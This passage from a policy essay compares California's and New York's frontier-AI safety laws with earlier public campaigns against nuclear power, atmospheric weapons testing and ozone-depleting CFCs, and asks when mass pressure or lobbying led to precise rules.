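California's SB 53 follows most of Anthropic's 2024 proposal but omits the part Anthropic called the core, added liability after a catastrophe. Injured people can still sue under ordinary law, but the statute doesn't tell courts to consider the quality of the developer's safety plan. On liability, SB 53 is weaker than the law Anthropic had offered to support.

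The penalties also shrank. SB 1047 allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first offense and 30% for later ones. For a $200 million training run, those limits would be $20 million and $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. This comparison slightly overstates how much stricter SB 1047 was, because after the August amendments its penalties required harm or an imminent threat, while California can fine a company under SB 53 merely for failing to publish a document.

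### The RAISE Act after the legislature voted

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after its sponsors agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final terms come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

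| | Passed in June 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, or distilled from such a model | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Revenue above $500 million |
| Harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion |
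| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The lower casualty threshold made the law broader, but most of the other changes made it weaker or narrower. A less obvious loss was the clause on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to give it similar abilities. Suppose a company with little revenue distills 20 models from someone else's frontier model, at $6 million each. The earlier definitions would have covered the company because of its $120 million in total spending. Under the final version it has no duties, because none of its models comes near 10^26 operations.

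New York kept or added several provisions that California lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office every two years and pay its costs. Their safety plans must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California requires only a description of how they approach it.

Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to the RAISE Act to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's wording replaced much of the original text. President Trump had signed his order against state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed the bill, so matching California may also have been meant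 to answer complaints about a patchwork of state rules. Six months after the cuts, Alex Bores, the act's co-author, lost a primary in which an industry super PAC opposed him.

### "Kill switch" and other slogans

SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model. Both critics and supporters called this a kill switch, a term that doesn't specify whose copies the developer would have to shut down. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, said the requirement would destroy open-source AI, because developers can't control a model once other people have downloaded it.

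Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) found this criticism partly fair. A June amendment had limited the shutdown requirement to copies and modified versions that the developer controlled, but another phrase still referred to "a covered model" without that limit until the final amendments added it. The slogan badly oversimplified the clause, but the argument over it made the bill more precise.

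Other slogans did more damage, such as opponents' claim that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. The bill required "reasonable assurance," which its text explicitly distinguished from full or practical certainty. Brookings thinks the misreading probably helped get the phrase removed. Its replacement, "reasonable care," has centuries of legal precedent behind it but probably requires less rigorous safety work.

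The perjury penalty in California's SB 1047 applied only to people who knowingly lied in documents they gave the state, but the startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, still removed the penalty. Because perjury convictions are rare, this may have weakened the bill only slightly.

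Public arguments about a bill can also misstate its numbers. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* described critical harm as seriously hurting 100 million people, which made the rule seem much narrower than it was, since the bill's threshold was 100. *RTFB the RAISE Act* rebutted a claim that made the rule seem much broader, that it would burden 9,000 startups, when none of them would have had to do anything.

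### Buildings and bundled demands

An early version of SB 1047 described the relevant hardware precisely. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the bill defined a computing cluster as machines connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, and suitable for training AI. Running at full speed, a cluster with the minimum capacity would reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days, so the definition covered machines that could train a covered model in a practical amount of time.

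A data-center ban applies to the building, which neighbors can see and object to, rather than the computing cluster inside it. A limit in megawatts applies equally to a site that streams films and one that trains frontier models.

Bundling adds demands that have little to do with the original risk. SB 1047 would have required uniform price schedules for computing and AI models, which Anthropic called unrelated to preventing catastrophes. The bill's drafters included this clause before the wider public became involved, and it gave startups and large companies another reason to oppose the bill until Wiener removed the clause.

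CalCompute was also a separate goal, but it stayed in both bills. SB 53 reserves three of the 14 seats on CalCompute's planning consortium for labor representatives, which may have helped attract unions. CalCompute leaves the developers' duties unchanged, so bundling doesn't always make a rule less precise. Senator Sanders's data-center moratorium is a harder case because it ties AI safety to demands about jobs, electricity and subsidies.

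### How "super intelligence" and "safety" came to mean more

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence." *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. Agencies could therefore use the new name for software as ordinary as a spam filter.

Safety advocates use "superintelligence" much more narrowly than federal agencies do. Someone who learned the word from an agency might think that a ban on superintelligence would also cover spam filters. A bill can avoid this problem by including its own definition, but a petition or poll question usually has no room for one. The president broadened the word's meaning, so this is hardly an example of the public blurring a technical term.

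The meaning of "safety" has widened more gradually. In engineering, it usually means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that in AI the word has spread to new kinds of harm, such as discrimination and damage to democracy, and to milder ones, such as lower emotional wellbeing. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun."

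Fearnley and Habli also count existential risk as an expansion of the older meaning of "safety". Advocates who want to reserve the word for catastrophes are therefore defending one fairly new use against others. Fearnley and Habli think the widening causes conflict within the field but can also push developers to state which harms they have considered, and they don't judge whether it is good overall. Their evidence is a selection of documents, so it illustrates the wider meanings but doesn't measure how common they are.

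SB 53 avoids most of this problem because its main duties concern "catastrophic risk," which it defines with numerical thresholds and a list of causes. Loose use of a term in public debate can confuse a campaign for such a law more easily than it can change what the law requires.

### When a precise rule works badly

Exact thresholds can become outdated quickly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that algorithms were becoming more efficient by around 400% a year while computing also became cheaper. Suppose that $100 million buys exactly 10^26 operations when a bill like SB 1047 takes effect. A year later, the price of computing has halved, so a model must use 2 × 10^26 operations to reach the bill's $100 million threshold. Better algorithms have also cut the computing needed for a given ability to a quarter. A developer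 can now match the original threshold model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the amount that would bring a model under the bill.

Without the cost test, the threshold of 10^26 operations would cover more small companies as computing gets cheaper, even though their models may be well behind the frontier. Brookings explains that SB 1047's drafters added the cost test partly for this reason.

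Ball also notes that many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from reinforcement learning after the initial training. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act partly fix this by counting operations from both stages. Ball would rather regulate companies than individual models, because models change constantly. SB 53's revenue threshold is a step in that direction, but the governor's working group warned that a test of this kind could miss small developers of powerful models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. Three business associations repeated the warning when asking for changes to SB 53.

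Detailed instructions also have a drawback. Anthropic argued in 2024 that companies were still learning how to test for catastrophic risks, and that a law prescribing test methods could lock them into poor ones.

A simple rule is often easier to enforce. An inspector can see whether a company has built a data center, and revenue appears in its accounts, but outsiders can't easily count the operations in a training run. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, when it reviews the definitions, whether outsiders could verify who is covered. The 72-hour deadline in the RAISE Act is also simple, but a company could argue for much longer than that about whether an incident "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

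### Public conflict or private lobbying

Private lobbying removed far more identifiable provisions than public argument did. The Assembly committee lists 13 ways in which legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns," including ending audits and cutting penalties, and doesn't describe any public outcry behind these changes. In negotiations after the public vote, New York removed its ban on releasing dangerous models. The three business associations also wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation, but SB 53 doesn't provide that.

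Lobbying mostly weakened the bills, though some of the changes made them more precise, because "unreasonable risk" is vaguer than a list of documents that a company must publish. Public argument more often distorted what people thought the bills said. It also helped remove "reasonable assurance" and the perjury clause, but improved the shutdown clause.

The veto of SB 1047 could change this assessment, because it blocked the whole bill at once. It followed months of public controversy and heavy lobbying, and we can't tell from Newsom's stated reasons which mattered more. The two were also hard to tell apart, because Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz spread some of the most misleading claims, which made much of the public fight a form of industry lobbying.

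None of these bills drew the mass participation that data centers did in 2026, so they are better evidence that quiet bargaining can weaken a proposal than that a large public movement would preserve its wording.

SB 53 offers one encouraging sign about broad coalitions, because it remained a bill about catastrophic risk with the support of more than 50 organizations and companies, including unions, parents' groups and Anthropic. But the coalition couldn't keep the audits in the bill. The last amendments appeared only days before the committee's hearing on September 11, 2025, and the committee acknowledged that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

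## What mass opposition to nuclear power achieved and what it cost

The movement against nuclear power drew the mass participation that SB 53 and the RAISE Act never did, and its consequences can now be seen over half a century. It won bans and phase-outs in several countries but contributed much less to the detailed safety rules that American plants adopted after 1979. Closing working reactors in Germany also did a lot of harm, because coal plants replaced much of their electricity.

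### The small circle that ran American nuclear policy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a "virtual government monopoly" of the technology, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) history. Congress put the Atomic Energy Commission in charge and set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors, which left the commission responsible for both promoting the industry and keeping it safe.

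The Joint Committee was unusually powerful. It handled nuclear legislation for both chambers, and according to Power Magazine, the Senate agreed in 1951 that three Joint Committee members would also sit on its appropriations committee for atomic matters. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes an alliance of electric utilities, the commission and friendly members of Congress, each with something to gain from the others. In 1957, for example, Congress capped what a utility would have to pay after an accident.

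The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call an arrangement like this a policy monopoly. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, explains that it combines an institution that limits who takes part with a powerful idea that supports the institution. Here the idea was that nuclear power would provide cheap, peaceful energy. Once people accept the idea, the remaining questions, such as how to weld pipes, look technical, and few outsiders want to take part in deciding them.

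### How critics found ways in

A group shut out of a policy monopoly can take its case to another institution, a tactic Baumgartner and Jones call venue shopping. Opponents of nuclear power started with licensing hearings. A utility needed one federal permit to build a reactor and another to run it, and local opponents could intervene at both stages. Cohen's *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979) found that public participation had a major effect on licensing and plant costs for plants licensed between 1967 and 1978. Cohen blamed the regulators' inability to settle how much risk society should accept. As long as that question stayed open, opponents could raise it again at the next plant.

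Hearings could also change national rules. In 1972 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group founded at MIT, challenged the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown. The hearings ran well into 1973, and some of the commission's own researchers testified that they had doubts too. The commission then tightened its cooling standards.

Opponents could also turn to the courts. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had to weigh a reactor's environmental effects before licensing it. Licensing slowed drastically while the commission rewrote its procedures. Congress later transferred regulation to the NRC, which took over in 1975, and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. *Uranium Triangle* describes how the Joint Committee's work went to other committees whose members were less friendly to the industry.

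Baumgartner and Jones use nuclear power as their main example of a policy monopoly that collapsed in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. Their sources included records of congressional hearings and magazine articles indexed in the *Readers' Guide* (Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, *Studying Policy Dynamics*). For the 1993 book, they classified the articles by whether they were good or bad news for the industry. Coverage was mostly favorable in the 1950s and mostly critical by the early 1970s. Hearings became more frequent and more hostile, and more committees held them.

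Magazine coverage turned against nuclear power years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the accident can't have started the collapse. But the tone of articles is a crude measure of opinion, and editors and committees may both have been reacting to something else, such as rising costs.

Baumgartner and Jones also distinguish waves of enthusiasm from waves of criticism. In the 1950s, most people who took an interest in nuclear power liked it, and their attention helped the industry build its monopoly. The audience grew again in the 1970s, but the new attention was hostile. Whether Schattschneider's rule holds therefore depends on when the weaker side widens the fight, and critics who had tried it in 1955 would probably have lost badly.

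### What the movements won

| Place | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Wyhl, West Germany, 1975 | Protesters occupied the site and a court suspended construction | The utility never built the plant |
| California, 1976 | No new plants until the federal government has approved a way to dispose of high-level waste | Plants already under construction opened in the 1980s, but no new ones followed |
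| Seabrook, New Hampshire, 1977 | Police arrested 1,414 people who had occupied the site | One of the two planned reactors opened in 1990 |
| Austria, 1978 | Voters rejected nuclear power by 50.5% to 49.5%, and parliament banned it in December | The finished plant at Zwentendorf never operated |
| Sweden, 1980 | After a referendum, parliament set 2010 as the date for closing all reactors | Six of the twelve reactors still run |
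| Italy, 1987 | Voters repealed three legal provisions that helped the industry | The last plants closed in 1990 |
| Germany, 2001 and 2011 | Operators agreed to a gradual phase-out, and parliament later set a final date of 2022 | The last three reactors closed in April 2023 |

Winegrowers in Wyhl, a village near the French border, feared that steam from the plant would harm their vineyards. After police cleared the first occupiers in February 1975, about 28,000 people came to a demonstration, and many of them retook the site. Opponents elsewhere in Europe and in the United States copied the occupation.

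The occupiers at Seabrook failed to stop the plant, but its cost rose from under $1 billion for two reactors to more than $6 billion for one, and its main owner went bankrupt in 1988.

California's law came from the threat of a public vote, which gained opponents of nuclear power more than the vote itself did. In June 1976, the state's voters were about to decide on Proposition 15, which would have put much tougher conditions on nuclear power. Legislators passed milder laws a few days before the vote, and voters then rejected the proposition by about two to one.

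The law's wording was partly a result of preemption. *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (Heflin, 2023) explains that federal law overrides any state law grounded in concern about radiological safety. The Supreme Court upheld California's law in 1983 because the state had justified it on economic grounds, arguing that a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might become very expensive to run. A state could therefore stop a utility from building a reactor, but it couldn't require a specific safety improvement, such as a better valve.

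In Austria, the government itself widened the conflict in 1976 by launching a campaign to educate people about the benefits and safety of nuclear power. The campaign set off a public argument, and large demonstrations followed in 1977. The government lost the referendum that followed by 30,068 votes out of nearly 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted at resigning if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. The margin was so small that people voting against him could easily have decided the result. The ban on nuclear power lasted anyway, and attempts to reverse it died down after the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl.

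The Swedish and Italian ballots were less clear than their results suggest. All three options in Sweden involved an eventual phase-out, so people couldn't vote to keep nuclear power indefinitely. The Italian questions concerned the government's power to overrule towns that didn't want a reactor, payments to towns that accepted one, and the national utility's right to join nuclear projects abroad. None was about closing a plant. The vote took place a year and a half after Chernobyl, and the government treated the large majorities on these points as a rejection of nuclear power altogether.

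### Why similar movements got different results

Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared the anti-nuclear movements of four democracies. His explanation depends on how easily new demands can enter a political system and how well the government can carry out the policies it chooses.

| Country | Access for new demands | Ability to carry out policy | Result by the mid-1980s |
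|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Easy | Strong | A referendum and a planned phase-out |
| United States | Easy | Weak | New procedures and long delays, but no national decision |
| West Germany | Difficult | Weak | Long delays and a new Green party |
| France | Difficult | Strong | Construction continued with few changes |

Opponents spend most of their effort on hearings, lobbying and votes where they have easy access to policymaking, and are more likely to occupy a site where access is difficult. The government's strength affects what they can achieve. In the United States and West Germany, a court or a state government could hold up a plant even if national leaders still wanted it. The French government owned the utility, controlled much of its financing and had little to fear from judges. France canceled only two plants and came to get more than three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear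 power.

Later events reversed two of these results. Sweden still has reactors even though its movement had apparently won, while Germany has none. The West German movement had failed to change national policy through the existing parties, but many of its members helped found the Greens, who joined the national government in 1998. Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026) dates the phase-out agreement with the operators to June 11, 2001, more than 26 years after the occupation at Wyhl.

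Four countries are also too few to rule out other explanations. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that nuclear growth after Chernobyl slowed more in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, and suspects political capture by rival energy companies. West Germany and the United States had plenty of coal. France had much less, so a French government that gave up nuclear power would have had to import most of the fuel to replace it.

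In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb studied a larger sample of 18 wealthy countries before Chernobyl. Institutions mattered in this sample too, as did public opinion, divisions among elites and whether the movement's goal was achievable. The political conditions that helped a movement depended on what it was asking for.

### The precise reforms after Three Mile Island

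On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and the operators there caught the problem in time, but nobody made sure that operators at other plants learned from it.

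President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported in October. It found that the main problems were with people and organizations more than with equipment. The reforms matched that diagnosis closely:

- Operators had to practice on simulators and learn to diagnose failures that their manuals didn't cover.
- The NRC expanded a program that stationed its own inspectors permanently at each plant.
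- Utilities redesigned control rooms so that operators could see the most important readings.
- The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates reports of near misses.
- Each plant needed an emergency plan for the area within about ten miles.

Kemeny's commission, NRC staff and the industry worked out most of the details of the safety reforms. At least 65,000 people marched in Washington in May 1979, but they mostly wanted the plants to close, and few were asking for technical changes such as better simulators.

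The marchers may still have helped indirectly. Utility executives founded the institute partly because they feared that another accident anywhere in the country could end the whole industry, and that fear was more reasonable when so many people were already demanding that plants close. But the accident that had already happened might have frightened them enough without the protests. The earlier cooling standards are a better example of critics directly securing a specific reform, and those critics were a few scientists and lawyers at a hearing.

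Emergency planning, one of the precise reforms, later became a way to block plants, because a plan works best if the local authorities agree to take part. Massachusetts, whose border is close to the Seabrook plant, refused to help plan evacuations, which delayed the plant's license. Suffolk County also refused to help with planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. Shoreham's owner had spent about $6 billion on the plant and agreed in 1989 to close it before it had begun commercial operation.

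Governments also tightened safety rules after Chernobyl. GZERO Media (2026) reports that countries adopted faster shutdown systems and that global nuclear capacity kept growing, though more slowly.

### What it cost to close Germany's reactors

About 250,000 Germans protested in the days and weeks after a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011. Angela Merkel's government, which had extended the lives of Germany's seventeen reactors only a few months earlier, took eight of them offline almost immediately and never restarted them.

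Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the consequences of closing ten reactors between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million observations to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, weather, fuel prices and other conditions. They then estimated the effect of the closures by comparing the model's results for what actually happened with its results for a scenario in which the ten reactors had kept running at about 80% of capacity.

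Nuclear output was lower by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal made up 28.5 of these, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, with most of the rest coming from lignite, a dirtier kind of coal. The working paper put the net cost at $12.2 billion a year, in 2017 dollars:

| Effect of the phase-out | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage, at $50 per ton of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
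| Higher operating costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower accident risk and less waste | −0.2 |

The largest item is about 1,100 extra deaths a year, each valued at $7.9 million. The total depends heavily on that value. At $3 million per life, Jarvis and colleagues get $6.4 billion, although their own components add up to about $6.8 billion. A separate calculation based on air pollution monitor readings halves the cost of the deaths, to $4.3 billion. If the phase-out encouraged Germany to build more wind and solar power, the original total falls to $10.4 billion.

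The model has no standard errors, so the main estimate has no conventional range of uncertainty. The model explained 93% of the variation in a plant's annual output in data that wasn't used to fit it, but only 61% of the hourly variation. The version later published in a journal gave a lower range, €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

All these estimates are well above the benefit. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to break even. At $12 billion a year, closing the reactors early would cost about $250 billion over 21 years, which is a third of a high estimate for the cost of Fukushima ($750 billion). The phase-out would therefore break even if Germany would otherwise have had a one-in-three chance of such an accident in that time. According to a study they cite, there is an even chance of an accident on that scale somewhere in the world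 every 60 to 150 years. Germany had under 4% of the world's reactors, so if its reactors were as risky as the average, its chance of such an accident over 21 years was between 0.4% and 1%.

Even so, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. One likely reason is that the site of a nuclear accident is obvious, while nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. The closures' most powerful opponents, the four companies that owned the reactors, also lost less than one might expect, because their many coal and gas plants made larger profits once the reactors had closed.

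Germany would have avoided most of the extra deaths if it had closed its coal plants before its nuclear plants. Those deaths also resulted from closing existing reactors, so the finding can't be applied directly to a plant like Wyhl, which was never built. But halting new construction can also cause harm. Qian found that the construction delays after Chernobyl led countries to keep older, less safe plants running for longer.

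### Whether protest stopped American reactors

Economics may explain the decline of American nuclear power better than protest does. US electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, then less than half as fast. A utility planning for 7% growth would expect demand to nearly double in ten years. At 3%, demand would rise by only 34%, so the utility would need about a third of the extra electricity it had planned for. High interest rates and construction overruns also made reactors more expensive. Utilities eventually canceled more than 100 reactors, including every one they had ordered after 1973.

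Mass protest came too late to have started the decline in reactor orders. Orders had already been scarce for several years when utilities placed their last ones in 1978, a year after the mass arrests at Seabrook and a year before Three Mile Island. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) similarly treats the 1986 accident as only one of the industry's difficulties.

However, opponents had been intervening in licensing since the 1960s, and they contributed to some of the cost overruns. Suppose a utility has borrowed $1 billion at 10% interest to build a reactor, and a legal challenge delays the opening by two years. The delay adds $210 million in interest even if the utility wins the case and doesn't change the design.

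*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares nuclear plants with coal plants to separate the effects of politics from those of general economic trouble. Both suffered from high interest rates and weak demand, but organized opposition to coal was much weaker at the time. States with stronger environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. This is only a correlation, and stricter regulators in those states might have raised nuclear costs without any protest. Still, it makes it harder to argue that protest played no part in the cost overruns.

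I think slower demand would have ended most of the orders anyway, and that opposition made the surviving projects more expensive and the industry's recovery less likely, though this is hard to put as a percentage.

### Success by the movement's own measure

The German estimates assume that a working reactor is worth keeping, but many of the protesters at Wyhl and Seabrook thought that no reactor was safe enough, or that the waste would outlast any institution that promised to guard it. They saw a ban as the right response to the danger, and operator training as a way to make an unacceptable technology look acceptable. By that standard, the movement succeeded completely in Austria and slowly in Germany, and clearly lost in France.

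Widening the conflict helped opponents of nuclear power because people with different concerns could unite to block a plant. A winegrower worried about steam and a pacifist worried about bombs both wanted it stopped. Advocates who want to halt frontier AI would be in a similar position, but those who want audits would not.

The movement's measure of success leaves out whatever replaced the reactors. Some leading environmentalists of the 1970s openly preferred coal, at least as a "bridge fuel," according to *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*. They knew less than later researchers about how many people coal smoke kills, and few voters then worried about climate change.

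Some of the victories are now being reversed. The National Law Review reports that New Jersey lifted its 50-year de facto moratorium on new plants in April 2026, and that New York's governor wants 8.4 gigawatts of nuclear power. *Just Nuclear* (Righetti, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes a federal policy of rapid expansion, driven partly by demand from AI data centers. In Germany, Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026) reported in November that experts were calling for a return to nuclear power. A return would be harder for Germany than lifting a moratorium was for New Jersey, because Germany has spent years dismantling its reactors and can't easily restart them.

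## Public campaigns that ended in precise rules

Some mass campaigns have contributed to fairly precise rules, unlike the movement against nuclear power, which mostly won bans, delays and closures. Public fear of fallout helped bring about a 1963 treaty that banned nuclear weapons tests everywhere except underground, though this fell well short of what campaigners wanted. A consumer revolt against spray cans in the 1970s was an early step toward a 1987 treaty that set limits on eight listed chemicals.

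### Fallout in children's teeth

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded in the Pacific with about 1,000 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that such tests damaged anyone's health.

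Scientists and residents of St. Louis, working outside the government, measured the fallout by collecting more than 300,000 baby teeth. The explosions produced strontium-90, a radioactive substance that behaves like calcium, so it built up in cow's milk and then in the growing teeth of children who drank it. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the group announced in 1963 that children's uptake had risen thirty-fold since 1951. *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) gives a fifty-fold rise between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963. The different starting years may explain part of the gap. The teeth measured exposure, not illness, but one of the researchers presented the results to the Senate in support of the treaty.

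Many campaigners wanted all nuclear testing to stop. Within two weeks, 2,000 American scientists had signed the chemist Linus Pauling's 1957 appeal for a complete ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. The best-known campaign group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, ran an advertisement showing the pediatrician Benjamin Spock looking anxiously at a small girl. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to testing, as Boyer (1984) reports in *From Activism to Apathy*.

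### Why the treaty left out underground tests

The three powers had begun that halt in 1958 while negotiating a complete ban. The hardest problem was verification, because a small underground explosion looks much like a small earthquake on a seismograph. Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. They had to extrapolate from a single underground explosion of 1.7 kilotons.

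New American tests then suggested that detection would be harder. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes a 1959 meeting at which American and Soviet scientists interpreted the same measurements along national lines. If Y is an explosion's yield in kilotons and M is the magnitude of its seismic signal, the two sides' formulas were:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
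- Soviet: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

At one kiloton, log Y is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets expected 4.2. This difference mattered a great deal because small earthquakes are so common. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would produce signals larger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets' final figure was 3,000. The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, so the dispute was mostly about small explosions, which a cheater would be most likely to try.

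The Americans also argued that a large underground cavity could weaken an explosion's signal by a factor of up to 300. The physicist Hans Bethe defended this theory even though he supported a test ban, so politics didn't determine every scientist's position. Burr and Montford report, however, that the US Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, and that secrecy delayed the correction for years.

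By early 1963 the remaining dispute was largely over inspections. The United States had once wanted 20 a year, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three at most, and later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. The negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and banned those in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, which they could monitor without inspectors on Soviet soil. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

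Public pressure was only one cause of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Kennedy also wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, especially to China, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both the American and Soviet governments. American officials had first proposed the compromise, a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, in 1959, so campaigners did not have to invent it.

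The treaty greatly reduced the harm that people had measured. Strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half within four years, according to the History News Network. But China and France never signed and kept testing in the atmosphere, and the superpowers kept developing weapons through underground tests. Boyer notes that the United States held more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. That comparison makes the treaty look slightly worse than it should, because testing had halted for nearly three of the earlier years. Still, the physicist Bernard Feld had good reason to call the treaty both an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster."

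Campaigners had hoped that the treaty would be a first step, but many of their supporters left the movement. Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's 1964 convention, and the group disbanded. The share of Americans who named war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965. Better relations with the Soviet Union explain some of this decline. Boyer also thinks that the danger felt less real to people once the explosions were out of sight.

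### Experts who could no longer claim to be neutral

The test-ban debate also damaged the scientists who had supported the treaty. A reader's comment on Leicht's essay about AI safety policy quotes a study of their campaign by the historian Paul Rubinson. The treaty's supporters had relied on their expertise to argue for a ban, but equally qualified scientists told Congress that it was unworkable or undesirable. According to Rubinson, this weakened both the test ban as an arms-control measure and the public image of scientists as objective experts. Even before the treaty, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962) stated that scientists' political advice "cannot be considered Olympian."

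Scientists who warn about AI have had a similar experience since 2023. But the baby-teeth measurements were less vulnerable to this kind of attack than predictions about Soviet cheating, because other people could repeat them. Researchers in several European countries also found that strontium-90 rose sharply during testing and fell sharply after the treaty.

### Spray cans and the first ozone rules

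In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers used CFCs mainly as propellants in spray cans, but also as coolants. That November the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked regulators for an immediate ban on spray cans containing CFCs, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975).

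Regulators turned the group down in July 1975, saying the evidence was insufficient. By then Oregon had passed the first state ban and Johnson Wax, a large manufacturer, had promised to stop using CFCs, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, says consumers quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. The EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports a smaller decline, with CFC releases from aerosols falling 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

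The federal ban took effect in stages from October 1978, with exemptions for some medical sprays, insecticides and aircraft maintenance products. Many companies had already switched to other gases or mechanical pumps, so EPA expected that consumers might not notice any difference. The Consumer Product Safety Commission reported an estimate that the aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, but consumers might save money.

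Scientists had not yet discovered the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had called the theory "purely speculative," and most of the evidence was indirect. Sunstein attributes the public response to the vivid threat of skin cancer and the small sacrifice required. European governments had access to the same science, but their publics were fairly indifferent, and most of these governments settled for voluntary codes. The comparison suggests public pressure mattered, although European producers also had more to lose. Britain, for example, earned a lot of foreign currency from CFC exports.

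### What the Montreal Protocol required

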